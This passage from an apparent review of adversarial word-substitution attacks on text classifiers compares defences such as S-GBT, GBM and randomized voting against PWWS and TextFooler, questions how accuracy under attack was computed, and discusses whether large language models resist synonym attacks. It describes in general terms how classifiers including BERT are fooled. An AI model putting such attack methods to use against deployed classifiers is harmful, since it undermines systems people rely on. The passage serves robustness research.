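| Yahoo! Answers, GBM | 73.0% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
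| Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT | 66.4% | 88.0% | 89.8% |

On Yahoo! Answers, the S-GBT model's reported accuracy is 66.4% without an attack and 88.0% under PWWS. The second figure is higher because the paper calculates accuracy under attack only over texts that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand, so S-GBT withstood PWWS on about 58% of all texts (66.4% × 88.0%). The older defences' figures under attack are all below their ordinary accuracy, which suggests that they may cover all texts. If so, GBM does better than S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers, at 67.0% against 58%, and the two are about equal on IMDB, at 76.8% and 76.1%. This is only a suspicion, because the paper gives the same definition for every row, but the reported gains of 20 points or more need checking.

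Hauser and colleagues also vote over random replacements, but offer no guarantee. They first train BERT on texts with neighbouring words swapped in. For each new text, they make eight versions with 40% of the words replaced and add up the outputs. TextFooler's success rate on AG's News fell from 85.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%. The vote could also detect attacks by flagging texts whose label it changes.

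This defence may not depend much on synonyms. With the same training, blanking out a random 5% of the text cut TextFooler's success rate to 14.1%. Many adversarial texts seem to work only with one exact combination of words, so almost any change restores the right label. An attacker could still search for texts that survive the vote, but Hauser and colleagues did not test this.

### Newer classifiers

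Older types of classifier still fail almost completely when undefended, as the 2026 results for the LSTM show. BERT does little better when an attacker can see its probabilities and nobody checks the replacements. In tests by Hauser and colleagues, PWWS succeeded against BERT on 92% of Yelp reviews. PWWS had far lower success rates in tests by Chen and colleagues, who hid the probabilities from the attacker and used other tasks.

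None of these figures comes from a large language model. Such models may do better against WordNet attacks because they are trained on much more text. A word like "wassailer" may hardly appear in the few thousand reviews used to train a classifier, but it will appear many times, in context, in a training set that covers much of the web. That should weaken any attack that depends on rare words. It wouldn't help against a replacement that reads naturally but suggests the opposite sentiment, such as "deepest" for "dullest".

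Language models aren't immune, however. Tonni and colleagues mention a few successful attacks on them, and *S-GBT* cites work in which altered texts affected the models' answers in classification tasks. To find out how much word sense matters for these models, researchers would have to attack the same model with equal numbers of right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms, and have people check the label of every altered text that succeeds.
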